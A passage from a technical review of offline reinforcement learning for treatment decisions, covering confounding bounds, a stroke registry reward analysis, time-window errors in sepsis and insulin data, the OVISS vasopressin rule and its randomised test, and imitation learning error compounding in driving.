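The same paper therefore develops bounds for problems in which hidden causes affect only one decision. In sepsis, for example, a doctor may use unrecorded information to decide whether to start antibiotics, while later care follows standard protocols. The researchers tested the bounds on simulated patients, with a hidden variable that changed the probability of receiving antibiotics from 31% to 69%. They define Γ by comparing two patients with identical records, which gives a value of 5 here and would give 9 instead of 3 in the drug example. A simple bound could show that starting antibiotics was better only up to an assumed Γ of 1.75. The researchers' tighter bound could show this up to 5.6, which was enough to reach the right conclusion because the actual Γ was 5. Estimation became difficult beyond about ten decisions because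 too few records resembled the new policy.

Kallus and Zhou allow hidden causes to affect every decision, but assume that past treatment does not influence those causes. A patient's income might meet this condition, but a nurse's unrecorded impression of how the patient responded to the last dose would not. Their bounds are as narrow as the data and assumptions permit, but calculating them exactly is impractical for more than a few states. Kallus and Zhou test both methods only on a two-state problem and a grid of nine squares. Neither method is therefore ready to certify a policy for long treatments with hundreds of measurements per patient.

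### An apparent gain that came from the reward

Recorded confounders can also distort an evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke cases from 20 hospitals and based its main analysis on 44,894 patients admitted after the national guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, the policy selected one of six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

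The study first used the same reward to compare five families of algorithms: CQL, IQL, BCQ, imitation, and Decision Transformer, which treats choosing actions as sequence prediction. None showed a convincing advantage over the physicians. The study tried 14 versions of the reward in all, but used only CQL for the main tests of how the reward affected the result.

With a standard reward, FQE estimated that the CQL policy outperformed the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for deterioration in the first 72 hours raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the larger apparent gain was only 0.06 of a point per patient. Still, a research team could have concluded from such a low p-value that its policy worked.

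The reward was based on how disabled patients were after three months, which depended heavily on how ill they were on arrival. The study therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available at admission, excluding treatment. This model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, and the study subtracted its prediction from the actual outcome so that the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected.

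Suppose the model predicts a score of 4 for one patient and 1 for another, and they end up at 3 and 2. The original reward is higher for the second patient's treatment, because that patient is less disabled. The adjusted reward is higher for the first patient's treatment, because that patient did one point better than predicted and the other did one point worse.

Adjusting both the final outcome and the penalty for early deterioration reduced the estimated gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.002 to 0.007, so the data are compatible with no gain or a very small one. With disability after one year as the outcome, the estimate fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843).

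In theory, this adjustment should not change the comparison between two policies. Both start with the same patients, so subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition at admission changes both averages by the same amount. The fall in the estimate suggests that the value models had not fully separated the effect of treatment from the effect of severity. They probably overestimated the benefit of some treatments because the patients who received them already had a good prognosis, and FQE probably had the same error because it was trained on the same records. Some of the fall may also come from a change in the policy, since CQL learned a new policy from each reward.

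This kind of error can pass an ordinary check for hidden confounding. The study calculated an E-value, which estimates how strongly a hidden cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the false gain was 18.37, which would normally be reassuring. But the calculation concerns causes missing from the analysis, and the problem here was severity, which the registry had recorded. The figure is also rough, because the study used a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error, and other ways of calculating the standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302.

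### How strong the stroke evidence is

A method from outside RL supports the main finding. It fits separate outcome models for patients who did and did not receive statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. After the same adjustment for prognosis, the apparent benefit of statins fell by 75%, to 0.05 of a Rankin point, which is clinically small.

According to the study's formulas, the original three-month reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery. The adjusted reward dropped both, which may explain some of the fall. The one-year comparison is cleaner because its two final rewards use the same scale and differ only in what they subtract.

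The p-values are also less certain than they look, because the results behind them were not independent. Each reward had 15 results, which came from splitting the patients five ways and repeating this with three random starting points. The training groups overlapped, so p = 0.0002 probably overstates the evidence for the original gain. The estimate was also unstable. Adjusting only the final outcome moved it to −0.0065, and adjusting early deterioration too brought it back to 0.0025.

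Adjusting for prognosis can remove real benefits along with false ones. When the study added artificial treatment effects to the data, the adjustment removed about a quarter of each. The estimate after adjusting the final outcome was 0.0033. Correcting for this loss would raise it to about 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a Rankin point.

The registry was also a poor test of whether RL can improve a sequence of decisions. More than 98% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so the problem was close to a single decision. The hospitals were specialist centres that already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The null result is therefore little evidence about RL for sepsis treatment or heparin dosing, where patients' conditions change from hour to hour.

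The study proposes six checks for anyone who reports that a policy learned from records beats clinicians:

1. Report FQE, and do not rely on the learner's own value estimates if they are at least twice as high. In about 450 training runs, they were 5 to 131 times as high.
2. Do not rely on importance sampling if the effective sample size is below 10% of the number of patients.
3. Calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result.
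4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Compare the result with causal methods that do not use RL.
6. Check whether results for subgroups are stable, and treat them as ideas for trials.

The fourth check is the main new contribution, and it takes little enough effort to become routine. The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. Passing the checklist would not rule out a hidden cause, because the third check depends on a judgement about what is plausible.

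### Actions paired with the wrong moment

Clinical staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, while most offline RL algorithms are designed for data with one state and one action at each regular time step. Researchers therefore divide each hospital stay into windows of equal length. They usually average the measurements in each window and combine the treatments into one action. A 2018 sepsis study used four-hour windows, and most later researchers copied this choice. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour windows for at least some of their analysis.

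When researchers pair a summary of a whole time window with an action taken inside it, the data meant to explain the action also include its effects. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 8:30. A nurse starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 9:30 until the window ends at noon. The average for the window is close to normal, so the algorithm learns that clinicians give vasopressors to patients with nearly normal blood pressure.

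The resulting policy would also act at the wrong time. The summary is not complete until noon, three hours after the nurse's decision. A hospital would have to apply the policy's recommendation to the next window, although the algorithm learned what clinicians did in the previous one. Tang and colleagues describe this misalignment in *Off by a beat* (2026).

Researchers can correct the timing by moving the actions one step, so that the summary for 8:00 to 12:00 is paired with the treatment given between 12:00 and 16:00. Sun and Tang do this, so the state contains only information that was available before the decision. Without the correction, a retrospective evaluation is unlikely to reveal the error, because the test records have the same faulty pairing as the training records.

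### How the correction can reverse cause and effect

Moving the actions one step keeps future information out of the state, but it can also remove the measurement that prompted the action. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of eight minutes.

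Suppose a patient's glucose is normal until 8:00 but reaches 14 mmol/L at 10:10, above the study's threshold of 10 for a high reading. A nurse increases the insulin at 10:24. With four-hour windows and the one-step correction, the increase appears to be a response to the normal readings from before 8:00. The high reading falls in the same window as the increase, so it appears to result from the extra insulin. An algorithm could learn from such records that insulin raises blood glucose.

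Even one-hour windows reversed more than 70% of the pairs in this way, and wider windows reversed more. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If windows start at random times, two events 14 minutes apart will fall in the same one-hour window about 1 − 14/60 = 77% of the time, and in the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose, and many windows combined several insulin changes into one.

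Researchers who use windows still need the one-step correction, because a policy cannot act on measurements that have not been taken yet. But when staff respond within minutes, no pairing of four-hour summaries with four-hour actions can show what they were responding to.

Shorter windows reduce the problem but require more decisions per patient. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients, whose records covered up to 80 hours. A full record contains 20 decisions with four-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows, so each importance weight is a product of many more factors when windows are shorter. They had to cap the weights to keep the comparison workable. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows did best overall when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed with a different version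 of the algorithm. These results are weak evidence about patient outcomes because they come from weighted importance sampling on the same kind of records.

### A trial on simulated patients

Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients from a type 1 diabetes simulator to test how much windows affect a policy in use. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. The researchers changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.

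They first trained a policy online in the simulator to act as a competent but imperfect clinician, and used it to produce ten million recorded steps. They then prepared the same records in four ways: with the original timing, with a separate decision every ten minutes, with two-hour windows and with four-hour windows. They trained an imitation program, IQL and CQL on each version, repeated each combination 50 times, and tested the policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

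With the original timing, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the simulated clinician whose records they had learned from. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original timing. Two-hour windows were less harmful, but no policy trained on them beat the clinician either. IQL and CQL guard against actions with little data, but this did not protect them from windows that misrepresented what had happened.

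Splitting the records into ten-minute decisions was better than using windows, though only IQL improved on the clinician, and only slightly. This splits a two-hour infusion into 12 separate decisions. A policy trained on these records will choose doses as if it could correct them ten minutes later, which may be impossible when the next decision is two hours away.

The researchers also used FQE to predict how each policy would perform. The predictions were fairly accurate for the original records and the ten-minute version. But FQE predicted that the policies trained on windows would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as they did. A hospital that relied on this evaluation might have started a human trial of a policy worse than its existing care.

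This experiment is strong evidence that windows can cause harm, because the researchers changed only how the data was prepared and then measured the true result. The size of the effect in hospitals could be quite different. The simulated decision times were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas nurses check unstable patients more often. The simulated state also included only a few measurements, so averaging them may have destroyed more of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record. The researchers did not test model-based algorithms.

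They recommend keeping the original times and using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the MDP in which the interval between decisions can vary. The target for Q-learning then becomes

target = r + γ^Δt max Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. If γ is 0.99 for each ten-minute step, the value of the next state counts for 99% when the next decision is ten minutes away and 89% when it is two hours away. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already proposed offline RL of this kind, so the windows are not a technical necessity. Yet when Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare, they found that 43 had converted their data to regular intervals and only one had explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

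### What more data can correct

Random error shrinks as records accumulate, but an error in what the records represent does not. For an estimate based on n patients,

average squared error = bias² + variance/n

In the drug example, the true difference in mortality is zero, but the recorded difference is 20 percentage points, so the bias is 20 points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 24 points. With 100,000 in each group, the interval narrows to 19.6 to 20.4 points, but the bias is still 20 points.

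The guarantees in the previous two sections control only the random part of the error. A statement such as "with 95% probability, the new policy is no worse than the old one" covers datasets that could have come from the process the theorem assumes. If a hospital's table makes insulin appear to raise glucose, the theorem applies to an imaginary patient in whom it does. The proof is still correct, and the algorithm may satisfy every condition that a program can check from the table. A low δ, a large penalty for uncertainty and a separate set of test patients do not correct the mistake about insulin.

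Timing errors are easier to repair than hidden causes. Hospital databases usually store the time of each measurement and dose, so researchers can rebuild the dataset from the original entries. They can also count reversed pairs before training, as Frost and colleagues did.

No such repair exists for a cause that nobody recorded. A hospital can start recording the missing information, or randomise some decisions so that the hidden cause no longer influences them. Sensitivity bounds can help it decide which policies justify that effort. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their bounds this way, as a guide to further data collection or a randomised trial "rather than as an outright replacement".

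## Sepsis and diabetes: from retrospective claims to patients

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment is the most studied medical use of offline RL, largely because of the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors to keep their blood pressure up, and doctors disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician recommends a dose of both every four hours.

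The team trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They described each patient in each four-hour window with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which became the states. The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. With so few states, they could estimate the transition probabilities by counting and then calculate the best policy for the resulting MDP.

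The data are sparse even for this simplified problem. The records covered about three days per patient, or 18 windows, so there were at most about 307,000 recorded decisions. With 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action, that is an average of at most about 16 decisions per combination. Clinicians strongly prefer some doses to others, so many combinations must have had far fewer.

The researchers trained 500 versions, estimated the value of each by weighted importance sampling, and kept the one with the highest lower bound. They evaluated that version on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals and concluded that its choices were, on average, reliably better than the clinicians'. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

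Testing on data from other hospitals removes the bias from picking the best of 500 scores, but it does not remove hidden causes or increase the number of records that match the policy. The mortality pattern is even weaker evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves from random treatment and no treatment.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the paper's main claim in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* The policy is optimal only for a 750-state model estimated from counts in the records. The model may put two patients with similar measurements in the same state and recommend the same amount of fluid for both, which could be dangerous if one has heart failure.

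In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) examined how much such a policy depends on its designers' choices. They trained a deep version of Q-learning on the same kind of sepsis data, varying the input measurements, the way the network summarised a patient's history, the length of the time windows, the reward and the random starting point. Each of these could change the learned policy significantly, so two research teams could make equally reasonable choices and recommend different doses for the same patient.

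### From recommendations to doctors' decisions

Several of the AI Clinician's developers later studied its safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous scenarios in sepsis treatment, then looked in the records for decisions that would expose a patient to one of them. In three of the four scenarios, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made, and in the fourth there was no significant difference. The researchers then retrained the system with a reward that penalised such decisions, which made it safer by this measure without lowering its estimated performance.

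This kind of check is easier to trust than an estimate of survival because it doesn't require researchers to predict what would have happened to patients. They can tell whether a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with very low blood pressure just by looking at its recommendations. But the check covers only the four listed hazards, and a policy could avoid them all and still be worse than current care.

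The AI Clinician only gives advice, so its effect also depends on what doctors do with that advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed patient cases to 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Seeing an AI recommendation significantly changed the doses they prescribed. Adding a simple explanation did not increase this influence, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they had been influenced.

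*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), by some of the same researchers, studied doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and an AI display. The doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. Human supervision is less likely to catch advice that is only slightly worse than usual care, since a doctor would have no reason to find it strange. The doctors also knew they were in an experiment, and a real ward has many more distractions.

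### A rule for starting vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Doctors treating septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, but do not specify exactly when. OVISS used RL to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin.

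The study covered 14,453 patients in 232 American hospitals. The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and kept 628 others from the same hospitals for a first test. The remaining 10,217 patients came from three separate datasets. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the algorithm received 14 changing measurements and fixed facts such as age, and chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the dose of norepinephrine.

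The learned rule was much more willing to use vasopressin than clinicians had been. These are the figures for the three external datasets, with medians for the moment when vasopressin started:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0–24) | 9 | 7 |

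Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the rule's total reward, which was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours when a patient's treatment agreed with the rule to hours when it did not, adjusting for differences between the patients. The odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died. If the odds ratio applied to a patient's whole stay, it would correspond to a fall in mortality to about 36%.

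CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the 19% as a reduction compared with usual care. That overstates the result, because usual care includes both hours when treatment matched the rule and hours when it didn't.

### How far to trust the odds ratio

One strength of the study was that the association with lower mortality appeared in all three external datasets, which came from different health systems. Another was that the researchers ran two tests designed to expose a spurious result. In the first, they checked whether agreement with the rule was linked to whether a death fell in an odd or even time block, which the rule could not plausibly affect. In the second, they replaced the rule with a crude one that always started vasopressin two hours after shock began. They found no significant association in either test.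 Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) praise the external validation and the range of checks in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its main example.

Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor interviewed by CHEST Physician, said the result reassured her about her own practice and about the guidelines, which she reads as favouring early vasopressin. She added that it did not show that RL makes the decision better than clinicians do.

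Other results in the same study were less encouraging:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care agreed with the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| One dataset, with hospital and ward features added | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour windows instead of one-hour | Not significant |
| Equal weight on each part of the reward | Not significant |

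An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. There is no medical reason why an hour is the right length for a window or 0.99 is the right discount factor, so a real benefit should not depend so much on these settings. The results could also vary because each change produces a different rule, and some rules are worse than others. But then a hospital would need a reason to believe that the researchers had picked the right settings, and the records can't provide one.

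The reward is a particular concern. According to Murray and colleagues, the algorithm lost 20 points when a patient died and gained one point for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. They warn that such small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for a death 100 hours away is 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 points at the start. Eight hourly reductions in norepinephrine, beginning immediately, would be worth about 7.7.

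Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large randomised trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed this effect but found no overall reduction in mortality. An algorithm rewarded for lower norepinephrine doses could therefore learn to recommend vasopressin for nearly everyone, even if the drug did not prevent any deaths.

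Importance sampling also provides less evidence than 10,217 patients would suggest, because at most one in six had treatment that matched the rule from beginning to end. Clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338. The rule never recommended vasopressin for another 1,333 of the external patients. Even if none of them received it, at most 338 + 1,333 = 1,671 patients had matching treatment. In the much smaller internal test set, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

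### What a hidden cause would have to do

OVISS reported an E-value of 1.46, far below the stroke study's 18.37. For a harmful association, the standard formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. A protective association is first turned upside down. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation to the risk ratio, so here RR = 1/√0.81 ≈ 1.11 and E ≈ 1.46. A hidden factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival 46% more likely could account for the whole association. To widen the interval enough to include no effect, a factor of about 1.27 would do.

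Murray and colleagues list several such factors that the model did not include: early antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures and successful control of the source of infection. A team that gives antibiotics promptly may also be quick to start vasopressin, and its patients would then do better for reasons unrelated to vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may partly reflect closer monitoring.

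Severity of illness could produce the same pattern. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports much higher mortality among patients who started vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses or high lactate levels, and attributes this to how ill they were, not to the timing. A patient who receives vasopressin late, on a high dose of norepinephrine, has usually been getting worse for hours. OVISS adjusted for measured severity, but its hourly averages could miss a rapid decline. In the experiment on timing, even one-hour windows had reversed most of the insulin decisions.

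When care agreed with the rule, the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function were 53% lower, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 0.49. That is a very large effect for a change in when one drug starts. The narrow interval rules out chance as the explanation, but it does not rule out differences between the patients.

Earlier randomised trials gave some reason to expect a smaller benefit. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that in VASST, 35.4% of patients died within 28 days with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among patients with less severe shock, the death rates were 26.5% and 35.7%. This is the main experimental support for starting vasopressin early, but it comes from a subgroup, and the trial's test for whether the effect differed by severity gave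 p = 0.10.

Murray and colleagues cite a combined analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, or twice the reduction in risk. The two results are compatible, since 0.90 lies inside the interval and most of the trials tested whether to give these drugs, not when to start them. Still, the combined analysis suggests that a reader should have expected a weaker effect than an odds ratio of 0.81.

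### A randomised test of early vasopressin

When OVISS appeared in March 2025, a trial that could test its central idea was already under way. The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho and compared two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. Staff were advised to add it when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine.

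Each hospital began with one of the two thresholds, chosen at random, and switched between them every month. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, explain that this design reduces the influence of differences between hospitals and seasons. The trial included every adult treated for septic shock. It grouped patients by the threshold in force when they first qualified, regardless of the treatment they later received, so a doctor's judgement about who was sickest could not determine a patient's group. OVISS could address the influence of such judgements only by statistical adjustment.

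Doctors could depart from the advice. Both thresholds were within normal practice, and an ethics board allowed the trial to proceed without individual consent, partly because treatment often has to start within minutes. The hospitals built the thresholds into their electronic ordering system and collected most of the data from routine records, which let them run a large trial with little extra work for staff.

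The result came in October 2026. Among 3,959 patients, early vasopressin did not improve survival over 28 days, shorten hospital stays or speed recovery, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common in the early group, but the researchers found that it did not significantly affect outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion that may be unnecessary. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or any other outcome.

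VASSPR tested the part of the OVISS claim that a doctor could most easily act on, that starting vasopressin at lower doses of norepinephrine saves lives. Its two thresholds fit the comparison well because clinicians in OVISS started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37, close to the higher threshold, while the learned rule started it at 0.20, about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If earlier treatment explained the lower mortality in OVISS, the group with the lower threshold should have done better.

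The trial did not test the learned rule itself. That rule takes account of lactate, organ failure and time since shock began, so it can start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses in different patients, and its benefit might depend on those distinctions. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with three simple rules and found that following any of them was linked to higher mortality. But the simple rules were weak comparisons. One waited until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, almost twice the dose at which clinicians typically acted. Murray and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer test. Since the learned rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, any advantage over a simple rule would have to come mostly from when it starts the drug, not from which patients receive it.

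VASSPR could also have missed a modest benefit. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, and the choice of threshold could not affect the rest. Suppose early vasopressin lowered mortality by five percentage points in that 70%, roughly the effect that OVISS suggests. The difference across all patients would be 3.5 points, and a trial with 3,959 patients would have about a 70% chance of detecting it. VASSPR therefore makes a benefit of that size less likely but does not rule it out, and it makes a much larger one improbable.

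This sequence supports one premise of the argument for guarantees, because a policy with a convincing retrospective score rested on an idea that a randomised trial could not confirm. The lower end of the interval for the policy's advantage was well above zero, so a hospital whose statistical guarantee required only a positive lower bound would have approved it, which may have been a mistake. The trial also weakens another premise, that testing a treatment rule in practice is too slow or too difficult. It enrolled nearly 4,000 critically ill patients in 18 months, which suggests that such testing is feasible for a common condition whose outcome is known within weeks.

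### Policies that have reached patients

Very few learned treatment policies reach a trial. Of the 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three included a trial in humans. Zhao's evidence ladder ranks policies by type of evidence, from retrospective results through silent use to controlled studies. Adding patients to a retrospective dataset does not raise a policy's rank, so OVISS, with 14,453 patients, ranks below some trials with fewer than 20.

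Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the best known of the three trials, on insulin for type 2 diabetes, in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They trained a model of how patients' blood glucose responds to insulin, and a policy then learned doses by interacting with that model. Before using the policy on patients, they compared its recommendations with doctors', including in a blinded expert review.

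The trial involved 16 hospital patients, with doctors supervising the doses. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood glucose. This is good evidence that the system can work in a ward under supervision, but there was no comparison group to show whether it doses better than doctors. Patients in hospital receive regular meals and frequent glucose tests, so their glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care as well.

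A learning system's errors are easier to catch and correct in insulin dosing than in sepsis treatment, although an insulin overdose is dangerous. Staff measure glucose several times a day, so an error in one dose is often visible before the next, and they can treat low glucose with sugar. In sepsis, the most important outcome comes only at the end, after dozens of decisions, so a doctor supervising a vasopressin policy usually can't see whether it is working for a particular patient, as they could with an insulin policy.

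In the second trial, a learned policy controlled deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain to relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Most such devices stimulate continuously at a fixed strength. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used past recordings to train policies that adjust the strength in response to brain signals. They tested these policies on four patients during monthly clinic visits. The policies controlled symptoms about as well as continuous stimulation while using significantly less energy.

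The researchers had also estimated each policy's value from the old records before trying it, and the estimates ranked the policies accurately. Off-policy evaluation can therefore work in real patients. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the device records the brain signals its controller uses, and the effects of a change in strength appear quickly.

The third trial was in rehabilitation after prostate surgery, where a poor recommendation is far less dangerous than a wrong dose of insulin or a vasopressor. In all three settings, staff or patients also have a chance to notice when something is going wrong. None of the trials gave a learned policy unsupervised control over a drug for critically ill patients.

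### Documented harm

There is no documented case of a patient harmed by a deployed RL treatment policy. The known failures all come from retrospective or simulated studies, including the no-treatment policy for sepsis, the stroke policy and the insulin policies trained on time windows.

This clean record is weak evidence of safety because so few people have been exposed. The insulin and brain-stimulation trials had 20 patients between them. If a policy seriously harmed one patient in ten, there would still be a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of seeing no serious harm in 20 patients. The mobile-health trials were much larger, but they don't make up for this because participants received messages instead of drugs.

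The best known failure of hospital software for sepsis involved an alert that did not use RL. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the alert, which came from the records company Epic and was in use at hundreds of American hospitals. The alert missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Because it predicted an illness and did not choose a treatment, its failure is not evidence about RL. It does show that hospitals can widely adopt a system before anyone outside its maker has published a thorough test of it.

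The most likely harm from a policy like the OVISS rule would also be hard to notice. Among the 10,217 external patients, the rule would have given vasopressin to 5,698 more people than the clinicians did. If the drug neither saved nor killed any of them, the hospitals would have paid for thousands of unnecessary infusions, and a few more patients might have developed cardiogenic shock. Some patients with septic shock develop heart problems under any treatment, so no individual case would have looked like a software failure, and hospitals could have detected the increase only with a comparison group.

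## Learning to drive and to control robots from recorded behaviour

### What driving logs offer

Driving logs avoid several weaknesses of hospital records. They can be much larger. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model from NVIDIA, draws on 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. At ten decisions a second, that is about 2.9 billion decisions, compared with at most 307,000 for the AI Clinician. Cars also record sensor readings many times a second, so researchers can tell what happened before each action. The behaviour policy is also good, since human drivers rarely crash.

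Driving logs probably have fewer hidden causes too. A doctor may act on a patient's appearance, which nobody writes down, but a driver reacts mostly to things a camera can also record. The main exception is the destination, because a driver may turn left to get home, but designers can give the model this information. When NVIDIA's researchers gave a small version of their model the planned route, the average error of its best predicted path over the next six seconds fell from 0.96 to 0.79 metres. Designers can also hide causes by leaving data out. NVIDIA's cars had seven cameras, but the model used only two, both facing forward, so it could not learn that a driver had braked gently because a truck was close behind.

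Adding more of the same data eventually helps very little. In another test of a small model, with the amount of training held constant, increasing the number of video clips from 100,000 to 500,000 reduced the prediction error by 13%, but increasing it from 500,000 to two million reduced the error by less than 1%.

The logs also contain few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers seldom drift that way.

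### How small errors compound

Suppose an imitation program chooses the wrong steering angle in one of every 1,000 decisions when researchers test it on human logs. A drive of 1,000 decisions would average one error if errors had no further effect. But a steering error moves the car to a position the human drivers were never in. The program has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from anything in the logs.

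Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step in the situations the expert met, and let T be the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the copier ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

The square arises because an error can occur at any of T steps, and each error can spoil up to T steps. The table uses ε = 0.001 and compares this limit with two simpler cases.

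| Steps (T) | Cost if errors have no further effect (εT) | Cost if the car never recovers from its first error | Worst-case limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

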